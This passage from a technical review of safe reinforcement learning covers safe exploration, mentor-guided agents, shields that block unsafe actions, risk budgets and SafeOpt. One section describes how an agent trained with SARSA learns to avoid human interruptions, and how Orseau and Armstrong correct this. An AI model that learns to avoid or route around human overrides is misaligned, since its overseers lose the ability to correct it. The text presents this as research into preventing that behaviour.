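Moldovan and Abbeel considered defining safety by a list of forbidden states and actions, which would have been static pruning, but rejected the idea. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one share the same first move, so banning that move rules out the safe policy and permitting it leaves the unsafe one available. The number of times the agent takes an action can matter as much as which action it takes. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 2 per cent chance of wrecking a rover each time. If the rover must survive with probability at least 0.9, it can perform the manoeuvre five times (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904)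 but not six (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886). Static pruning cannot set this limit, because it either forbids the manoeuvre entirely or allows it any number of times.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. The agent first computes the best way home from each state, then the most informative exploration that satisfies the condition. The condition sometimes rules out trips that would have been safe. In their grid experiments, the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be.

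They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table gives the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, as measured by entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
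| none | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Restricting its actions improved its exploration, the opposite of what one would expect from the theorems on loss. Among the restricted rovers, though, those with a looser requirement learned much more.

The method depends on the agent having sensible beliefs about places it hasn't visited, since it has to judge a slope before driving down it. The agent also replans after every step and treats its current state as the new home, so δ limits the risk of each plan but not of exploration as a whole. A more basic limitation is that irreversible steps aren't always harmful. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that insisted on being able to return would refuse both actions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) still requires the agent to be able to return, but starts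 from a small set of states known to be safe and expands it as the agent gathers evidence.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action by watching someone more experienced. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either takes the action it believes is best or lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

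They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. Those beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee can't keep expecting to learn much for ever. The guarantee makes only the exploration safe, and Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

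In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison with the other agents favours Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

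Cohen and colleagues compare their approach with that of Abel and colleagues, in which an overseer blocks dangerous actions as they come up. They consider blocking better if the overseer can be trusted to recognise those actions, because it disturbs the agent less. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise one if an agent began it. A mentor's habits can protect against these sequences even if the mentor couldn't list them.

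Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, don't give their agent elaborate beliefs like Mentee's. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and it aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A high average payoff isn't enough, because a few risky steps can make the product very small. If an agent takes a 1 per cent risk on 1,000 of a million steps and none on the rest, its average risk per step is only 0.00001, but its chance of surviving them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

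The agent never observes its payoffs and can learn only by asking the mentor what to do. It generalises from one situation to another by an assumption called local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here μ_t(x,y) is the payoff for action y in situation x, π^m is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. In words, the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. So the agent can act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

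Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. A safety guarantee becomes possible when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't fatal. It is sufficient for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, meaning that some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of situations. The agent's extra risk compared with the mentor then goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

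The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to rewards in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. An agent that does itself irreversible damage therefore falls further behind the mentor at every step, even if it then acts as well as its damaged state allows. They prove that the agent's average loss per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both go to zero.

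The average loss may shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total loss over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on average loss takes a run 16 times as long when n = 1 and about 4 million times as long when n = 10. The agent also has no evidence from which to learn a better policy than the mentor's. If the mentor avoids a good action out of unfounded fear, the agent avoids it too, just as it would under a mistaken ban. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) overcame this limitation in problems with finitely many states, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one.

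### An override that sometimes fails

A human supervisor may also take over while an agent is learning, and this can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to prefer the boxes outside.

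Orseau and Armstrong model the override as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of its environment. The agent's own policy is π, and an interruption policy π^INT takes over during an override. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is near a cliff, and θ_t is the probability that the agent then obeys. A designer would naturally set θ_t to 1, but the agent might then never try some actions. So Orseau and Armstrong let θ_t start lower and rise towards 1. On the n-th visit to a state, one of their schedules is

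$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

with c and c′ above 0 and at most 1. To try a given action, the agent has to escape the interruption, explore, and then pick that action out of m. The probability of all three is at least cc′/(mn), and these probabilities add up to infinity. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, the product would shrink like 1/n² and exploration would no longer be persistent.

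Q-learning then converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, because its update doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next, whereas SARSA learns to avoid interruptions because its update does depend on that action. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, with γ = 0.5, one route gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a state where interruptions force an action that gives no reward. The other route gives 0.9 at every step and is never interrupted. The first route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half of the time. The second is worth 1.8, so SARSA learns to take it. To correct this, Orseau and Armstrong update SARSA with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the override has forced a different one.

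With several learning agents, interrupting one also changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this case, with the aim that agents learn how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. Exploration also has to fade more slowly than with a single agent. Suppose two agents can try some combination of actions only if both escape independent interruptions and both explore. The chance of this is the product of four probabilities. If each shrinks like 1/√n, the product shrinks like 1/n², which is too fast. If each shrinks like 1/∜n instead, the product shrinks like 1/n. On the 10,000th visit, with constants of 1, each agent would still ignore an interruption 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single agent.

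An override with θ = 1 and I(s) = 1 amounts to a static ban on every action the interruption policy never takes in s. If that policy always brakes in s, the agent can only brake there. Q-learning's update still includes the prevented actions, so the override can also cause the unmasked-maximum fault.

An override that sometimes fails avoids this problem, but it can't protect an agent from a fatal action. With four actions and c = c′ = 1, the probability of taking the fatal action on the n-th visit is at least 1/(4n), so the agent has at most a 26 per cent chance of surviving 100 visits. Orseau and Armstrong exclude this case from their theorems for Q-learning and SARSA by assuming that every state remains reachable from every other. They also assume the designer has chosen the right reward. Their method keeps interruptions from biasing the agent, which is useful when the interruptions prevent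 inconvenience or repairable damage. Once learning is over, the designer can set θ to 1 without changing what the agent has learned.

### Rules that bind only after training

If training is harmless, the agent can break the rules there and obey them once deployed. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent one set of cost limits for training and a stricter set for deployment. They compare this to rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water but can practise for 15 minutes in warmer water. In a simulator, the training limits can be infinite.

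Their method gradually lowers the limits during training. In one of their grids, the agent has to cross five river tiles to reach its goal, and the deployment limit is exactly five. Agents trained under that limit from the start with two standard algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learned to stay where they were. With both algorithms, agents found the crossing when the limit started higher and came down. The strict limit allowed the best safe policy but made it hard to find.

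Relaxing a rule can also do harm. In another grid, the agent may enter at most one river tile and has to walk around the water. Both algorithms learned to do this under the strict limit. When the limit was instead lowered on a fixed schedule, both ended up with policies that still broke it. Shperberg and colleagues then lowered the limit only once the agent's behaviour had settled within the current one, and added random noise if the behaviour had settled above that limit. This worked in both grids.

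They also tested a simulated car on three harder tasks, with five runs per setting. The adaptive timetable raised returns by 40 to 900 per cent for PPO and 15 to 80 per cent for CPO, compared with training under the strict limit. The PPO agents met the final limit, but the CPO agents often exceeded it with or without relaxed training, so the CPO agents' higher returns aren't evidence of better safe policies.

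This approach is acceptable if violations during training do no real harm. Shperberg and colleagues require either a safe training period or an accurate simulator. They can also bound the total cost of training when they use CPO with a steadily falling limit. For example, if the limit falls from 25 to 5 over 1,000 episodes, the agent may accumulate a cost of about 15,000, plus an allowance for the algorithm's errors, compared with 5,000 under the strict limit. That may be tolerable if each unit of cost is a paint scratch, but not if it is an injury.

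### Which optimum to aim for

Chen uses the unrestricted optimum as the standard of comparison, which is fair when the reward includes every harm that matters. In the lava grid of Abel and colleagues, the best unrestricted policy already avoids lava because of the penalty, so a correct ban does not rule that policy out.

Reward functions often leave out harms. If a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, the policy that earns the most reward may be to cut through a playground. A robot that never discovers this route earns less reward, but its designer shouldn't want it to go that way. A fair evaluation would compare the robot with the best safe policy, which here is to take the fastest route that endangers nobody.

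## Fixed shields: what is proved and what experiments show

To find the best safe policy, a designer has to turn a safety requirement into a set of permitted actions for every situation. The hard part is often timing. A fast car, for example, has to brake well before it reaches a cliff edge. A shield uses a safety rule and a model of the environment to calculate how early to intervene. Most designers compute the shield before training and don't change it afterward, so how much its bans reduce performance depends on how good the rule and the model are.

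### Building a shield from a rule and a model

The hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose valve has to keep each setting for three seconds, shows how this works. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. The agent's task is to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The designer builds the shield in five steps:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton that reads the water level and the valve setting every second and enters an error state if they break the rule.
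2. Write a rough model of everything the environment might do. Here, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, none when it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The model needs no probabilities or rewards.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment picks any water level that the model allows, the system picks a valve setting, and the system loses if it ever reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
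4. Find the winning region W, the states from which the system can avoid the error for ever, whatever the environment does. One way is to start with all the error-free states and remove any in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no way to stay in the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
5. In game state g, after observing the level l, permit the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

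where δ gives the next state of the game.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again.

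Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation of the rule in some environment that fits the model. With an exact model, the best policy under the shield is therefore the best policy that never breaks the rule. A rough model can reduce reward or allow violations. If the pipe never delivers more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres is safe, but the shield still forbids it, and the agent can't discover the mistake. If the pipe sometimes delivers 3 litres a second, the shield permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank may overflow.

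A shield's model reduces reward if it includes too many possibilities and safety if it includes too few. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove that, for agents that can't see the full state, a shield that only has to keep the agent out of bad states remains safe if its model contains transitions that never happen. A cautious designer will therefore add doubtful transitions to the model, and each one may cause the shield to forbid a useful action.

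### Blocking an action or replacing it

Like other bans, a shield can act before the agent chooses an action, or afterwards by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a substitute. The convergence argument requires the shield to always draw that substitute from the same probabilities in the same circumstances.

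After the shield replaces an action, the agent observes which action was executed and what reward followed, and it updates its estimate for that action as usual. It also has to update its estimate for the action it originally chose. Suppose a shield in the bridge problem replaces stepping onto the bridge with the safe action. One option is to assign the bridge a negative reward, so that the agent learns not to choose it. The other is to assign it the reward that the safe action earned, in which case the estimates for both actions approach 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

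That indifference is harmless while the shield is on, but without the shield, the agent might walk onto the bridge. Punishment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

One advantage of copying the reward is that the forbidden action's estimate moves from its starting value towards the value of its replacement, so the unmasked-maximum fault does no lasting damage. Under either option, the agent never learns that the bridge is worth 9.

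### When no action is completely safe

In many environments every action carries some risk, and a shield that insisted on perfect safety would permit nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for such cases and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, whose ghosts move unpredictably. They first watch the ghosts in small mazes to estimate how they move. A program then calculates r(a), the lowest probability of being caught within the next 10 steps if Pac-Man takes action a and plays as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits a if

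$$\delta\, r(a) \le \min_{a'} r(a').$$

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values are stricter. At 1 only the safest actions remain, and at 0 the shield permits everything. Suppose three actions carry risks of 2, 3 and 10 per cent:

| δ | Highest permitted risk | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% | the 2% action |
| 0.5 | 4% | the 2% and 3% actions |
| 0.1 | 20% | all three |

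Because the test is relative, the shield always permits at least one action. Oddly, this also makes it strictest where the agent could experiment most safely. If one action is perfectly safe, any δ above zero forbids every action that carries any risk, even one in a million. If the safest action carries a 30 per cent risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits risks of up to 60 per cent.

The test also does not limit the agent's total risk, because r(a) assumes that the agent takes the safest action at every later step. Suppose that at every step the safest action has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster and a more rewarding one has a 0.5 per cent chance. Over 10 steps, always taking the safest action gives a total risk of 1.0 per cent. Taking the rewarding action once and the safest action thereafter gives 1.4 per cent, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the rewarding action. But the shield permits it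 again at the next step, and an agent that takes it every time has a total risk of 4.9 per cent.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a fixed limit on each action's risk, calculated as if the agent made the worst possible choices afterwards. This would give a real guarantee, but they warn that such a shield may leave no permitted action or become "too restrictive". For example, an agent can safely walk along a corridor towards a staircase if it stops in time. If the risk is calculated as if the agent will go on to fall down the stairs, entering the corridor also counts as too dangerous, and the shield forbids it. When a shield is too strict and the agent stops making progress, they propose lowering δ temporarily, which makes the bans dynamic.

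### A budget for risk

A limit on the total risk should allow the agent to take a chance where it pays and be careful elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, achieve this by adding a number q to the state, the probability of disaster that the agent may still run. It starts at the designer's limit p. When the agent takes action a in state s, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to each state it might reach, subject to

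$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

P(s,a,s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and β(s′) is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from s′. For a disastrous state, β is 1. The agent may also choose between actions at random, and the first condition then applies to the average.

The rover that may perform a manoeuvre with a 2 per cent risk of wrecking itself, and must survive with probability 0.9, shows how the budget works. It starts with q = 0.1. A wreck uses up a budget of 1, so after a successful manoeuvre the rover has

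$$q' = \frac{q-0.02}{0.98}$$

left. The budget falls to 0.082, 0.063, 0.044, 0.024 and 0.004 over five manoeuvres. The rover can't then be certain of performing a sixth, but it may do so with probability 0.22, which uses up the budget exactly. A static ban on the original states couldn't set this limit, but in the enlarged state, which includes q, the permitted choices are fixed.

The budget also lets the agent take risks where they earn the most. Suppose a road leads left or right with equal probability, and each branch has a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The left shortcut is worth 10 points and the right one 2. If the overall risk limit is 5 per cent, the agent can assign a budget of 0.1 to the left branch and nothing to the right, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and earn 5 points on average. A shield that forbade any action with a risk above 5 per cent would block both shortcuts,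 while one that permitted 10 per cent would let the agent take both and exceed the overall limit.

The safety proof uses the average budget, which starts at p and cannot rise from one step to the next. The budget equals 1 in any run where disaster has struck, so if the probability of disaster exceeded p, the average budget would exceed p too, which is impossible.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. In practice they compute a slightly high estimate of β, because a low one could leave the agent with a risk budget smaller than the risk it can't avoid. As the estimate improves, the value of the best shielded policy approaches that of the best policy within the limit, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

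The best safe policy can earn far less than the best unrestricted one. If the rover earns 1 point per manoeuvre and may attempt up to 100, an unrestricted rover earns about 43 points on average before it is wrecked or runs out of attempts. The risk limit reduces this to 5. The risk-limited rover is still optimal in the theorem's sense, because the theorem defines optimality relative to the best safe policy.

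### When the model is uncertain

The risk budget depends on knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and designers seldom do. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each probability from samples. Their shield then assumes the worst values within those ranges. If an action never caused an accident in N tries, the upper end of the range for its accident probability is

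$$1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N},$$

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the truth. With τ = 0.05, 100 clean tries still leave a possible risk of 3.6 per cent, and it takes 368 to bring this below 1 per cent. All the ranges have to be right together, so τ must shrink as the problem grows. For 95 per cent confidence across 1,000 transitions, the number of clean tries rises to 1,055. Until then, an agent with a 1 per cent budget can't use the action freely even if it is harmless.

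If the true probabilities lie within all the ranges, every policy that the shield permits is safe. The 2026 paper also bounds how far the best permitted policy can fall short of the best safe policy in the true environment, and the gap closes as the data accumulate and the calculations become more exact. The bound is loose when the safety limit is tight. Even leaving sampling errors aside, if total reward lies between −B and B, the bound on the loss is 2Bε, with

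$$\varepsilon=\frac{e}{e+p-\beta_0}.$$

Here e is the largest error in the computed minimum risks and β₀ is the computed minimum risk from the start. With p = 0.01 and both e and β₀ equal to 0.001, ε is 0.1, so a calculation error of a tenth of a percentage point could lower the reward by a tenth of its whole range.

The experiments used two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. With few samples, the program sometimes couldn't build a shield that met the limit. When it could, the agents were very safe but earned less than they might have. With more samples, their rewards came close to those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with shields built from simple averages of the same samples often earned high rewards early on, but frequently broke the limit.

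Each safety evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5 per cent risk of an accident in each episode has a 46 per cent chance of completing all 15 without one. The theorem is therefore better evidence of safety than the test. The method also needs data on dangerous actions before it can judge them. Collecting that data is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable with a real machine.

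*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a shielding method that needs no model. It trains a network to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and its budget limits the expected total cost instead of the probability of disaster. When the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the shield picks randomly between that choice and the action estimated to be safest. For example, ignoring discounting, if the agent's choice has an expected cost of 1, the safest action has an expected cost of 0 and the remaining budget is 0.3, the shield allows the agent's choice 30 per cent of the time.

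With no model to rely on, the safety guarantee depends on the network. If its largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ_c, the expected cost may exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With γ_c = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee allows an excess of 20, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. The largest error of a network over all states is also hard to check, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds.

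The result about reward applies only to deterministic environments and compares shielded policies with the best policy within the cost limit. A later theorem in the same paper omits the cost limit, so as written it compares them with the unrestricted optimum. The paper's own introductory example contradicts that version. In the example, the best safe policy chooses at random between a higher-cost action and a lower-cost one, and earns 0.5. An agent with no limit would always take the higher-cost action and earn more.

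In six simulated robot tasks with three runs each, ProSh mostly kept its average cost within the limit, including during training, apart from some early violations. Most of the five methods it was compared with exceeded the limit in most tasks. The exception was PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state and changes the reward accordingly. PPO-Saute was the safest method overall and got the highest reward in one task, but it got almost no reward in the two tasks that involved steering around hazards to a goal. In those two tasks, ProSh got less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit.

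### Shielded and unshielded learners compared

Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments and usually learned faster. In one experiment, a simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface and made no difference to the score. In the water tank, both kinds of agent reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

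The rewards in the car and grid experiments already included penalties for breaking the safety rule. If the penalty is large enough, a correct shield removes no actions that the agent needs, as in the lava grid of Abel and colleagues. These experiments are good evidence that an agent with a correct shield doesn't have to crash to learn to avoid crashes, but they can't show the loss that the theorems describe.

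In one of the grids, the result also depended on what the agent recorded after a correction. A robot had to visit two coloured regions while another robot circled the centre. Only the agents that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path, and the others settled on a worse one. The shield enforced the same rule in each case and evidently permitted the best path, so the way the other agents learned caused them to miss it, rather than the shield's restrictions.

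Jansen and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents for 300 episodes in mazes of different sizes. Agents earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 points for being caught and 1 for every step. The table gives averages over training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
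| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The large differences combine the shield's effect on learning with its direct protection of Pac-Man during the scored episodes, which would raise scores even if the agent learned nothing. The agents also judged each position by only three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and were unlikely to come near the best possible play. A shield that looks 10 steps ahead couldn't stop three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

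The tests of the risk budget by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues come closer to measuring how much a shield reduces reward. In four of their grid tasks no episode can earn more than 1, so even the best unrestricted policy cannot average more than that. Shielded agents reached 1 or nearly 1 while keeping the risk below 5 per cent in two tasks and 1 per cent in the others. Shielding did slow learning in the two tasks with a pool of lava. Ordinary PPO agents learned almost immediately to go straight for the goal, whereas shielded agents needed much longer to find a route over a bridge or around the lava. CPO and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for risk also learned to respect the limits, but earned less than the shielded agents.

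In a fifth task, safety conflicted with reward. The agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty, but the safety rule let it use the faster of two filling speeds only 20 times in 40 steps, with a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding that limit allowed. The shielded agents improved with training but still lost points, as expected when the rule limits the most useful action.

The shield used correct probabilities in all the risk-budget tests and an exact model in the grids of Alshiekh and colleagues, so these experiments test shields under the conditions where they should work best. A needless ban caused by a poor model would reduce the reward, but apart from the 2026 tests with small samples, few of these experiments were designed to detect that.

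### A task where breaking the rule pays

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six grid tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Building these shields requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Unshielded agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, and shielded agents never did. Shielded agents also succeeded more often. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing randomly from all actions crashed after about 12 steps, while one choosing randomly from the permitted actions reached the exit after about 47.

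However, an unshielded learner can be easy to beat. In a task that involved slipping past patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner and scored −100, while the best policy scores 991.

Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off suddenly, agents broke the rule in 1,867 episodes during the rest of training, compared with 27 when it was faded out. So unlike the Space Invaders agents of Quint and colleagues, these agents could learn to avoid the forbidden actions, but they seem to have needed some experience of choosing without the shield.

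The clearest loss from a correct shield occurred in the Refuel task. A rover has to cross a 6 × 6 grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy, and it can recharge only at certain stations. Its movements are uncertain, so one charge may not be enough to reach the goal. The shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever going on could leave it stranded. An unshielded rover can take that risk. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps, but sometimes ran out of energy.

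In very short episodes the gambling rover earned more, because the shielded one ran out of time before it reached the goal. This advantage disappeared as the episodes grew longer. Suppose a cautious attempt takes 10 steps, including the trip back to recharge, and succeeds one time in four. A shielded rover then has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the goal in a 10-step episode and a 94 per cent chance in a 100-step one. The shield forbids the same gamble in both cases, but the longer episode gives the rover time for ten attempts, and its movements need to turn out well in only one of them.

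## Permitted sets that grow or change during learning

A fixed shield keeps any needless bans for as long as it is in use. Other methods start with a small permitted set and add actions as evidence of their safety accumulates. This makes the pruning dynamic for actions that the agent eventually gets to try, but an action stays banned permanently if the agent never gathers enough evidence that it is safe.

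### Widening a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method of this kind called SafeOpt. One intended use is choosing electrode settings for spinal cord therapy, where a bad setting may be painful. The agent repeatedly picks a setting x and observes a noisy measurement of its value f(x). It must never pick a setting whose value is below a threshold h. The designer supplies at least one safe starting setting and a constant L such that two settings a distance d apart differ in value by at most L × d.

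SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a statistical model of an unknown smooth function, and it gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including those the agent hasn't tested. Let l_t(x) be the lower end of the confidence interval for setting x at step t. The agent may add a new setting x′ if some permitted setting x satisfies

$$l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

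Even if the value falls as steeply as L allows between x and x′, it will still be at or above the threshold at x′.

Suppose there are ten settings in a row, the threshold is 0 and neighbouring settings can differ by at most 2:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The agent starts with setting 0. Once its tests have raised the lower bound on that setting's value to 2, it may add setting 1, and tests of setting 1 then let it add setting 2. Setting 2 is good enough for it to add settings 3 and 4. But setting 4 is worth only 1, so setting 5 might be worth as little as −1, and the agent stops expanding the set. It settles on setting 2, which is worth 5. Setting 9 is safe and worth 7, but the agent never tries it. The restricted optimum is therefore worse than the best safe policy,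 not just the unrestricted optimum.

This can happen even if every setting is safe, as all ten would be if setting 5 were worth 1. The agent would still stop at setting 4, because its measurements would also fit a function that dips to −1 at setting 5. Sui and colleagues point out that no safe method could do better with the same information. They call a setting reachable if repeated use of the rule can add it to the permitted set when the agent knows each value to within ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never picks an unsafe setting and eventually finds one whose value is within ε of the best reachable value.

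The proof requires very wide confidence intervals. After 100 tests with δ = 0.05, its formula gives a margin of at least 360 standard deviations, even if the measure of how much the tests can reveal about the function is only 1. Sui and colleagues note that overly conservative bounds slow the method considerably.

To enlarge its permitted set, the agent also has to test unpromising settings at the edge. SafeOpt therefore tests whichever setting has the widest confidence interval among those that might be the best and those that might allow it to add others. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the same approach to tune flight controllers, starting from one known to be safe. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, a simpler method that always tested the permitted setting with the highest upper bound sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor settings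 at the edge.

These simulations used 100 random functions with 100 starting points for each. They also included an unrestricted learner, which on average found better values than the best reachable one. The restriction therefore sometimes excluded better settings, although the unrestricted learner also picked unsafe ones. In tests on film ratings and on data from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and very rarely picked anything unsafe. The film test provides little information about lost reward, because all the methods quickly found a film with the top rating.

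### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's safety and reward depend heavily on L. In the ten-setting example, if L were set too low, at 0.5, accurate measurements of setting 0 alone would let SafeOpt add every setting up to 6, including setting 5, which is unsafe. If L were set too high, at 4, the agent could never leave setting 0 and would miss any higher reward at other settings.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most earlier methods because they add a critical hyperparameter of this kind, and relies directly on the Gaussian process instead. Sui and colleagues also suggest using the process's own confidence intervals in practice. But a Gaussian process also assumes a degree of smoothness, which determines how far a measurement at one setting counts as evidence about others. If this assumption is wrong, the agent may still add an unsafe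 setting, and SafeOpt cannot remove it because its permitted set never shrinks.

SafeOpt is restricted to problems where choosing one setting doesn't affect which settings are available next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) attributes SafeOpt's relatively simple algorithm and strong guarantees to this restriction. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* removes it with an extension called SafeMDP, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate whether state-action pairs are safe before the agent tries them.

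SafeMDP also requires the agent to be able to return, so it can rule out safe places for a second reason. Suppose the ten settings are ledges, and a robot can jump down from ledge 2 to ledge 3 but can't climb back. Even if ledges 3 and 4 are safe to stand on and the measurements at ledge 2 show this, SafeMDP still forbids the robot from going there.

### Interrupting a dangerous trial

The agent in the ten-setting example can't reach setting 9 because every trial has to run to the end. A robot can often stop a trial early. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to search for safe regions that SafeOpt can't reach. If each setting controls how a robot balances a pole, the robot can try setting 9 directly and switch to a reliable setting if the pole starts to tip. If it never has to switch, it has found a new safe setting without testing any of those in between.

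The robot needs to know when to switch and which setting to switch to. GoSafe therefore keeps a set of pairs (a, x), where setting a is safe if the robot starts in state x. It works in three stages:

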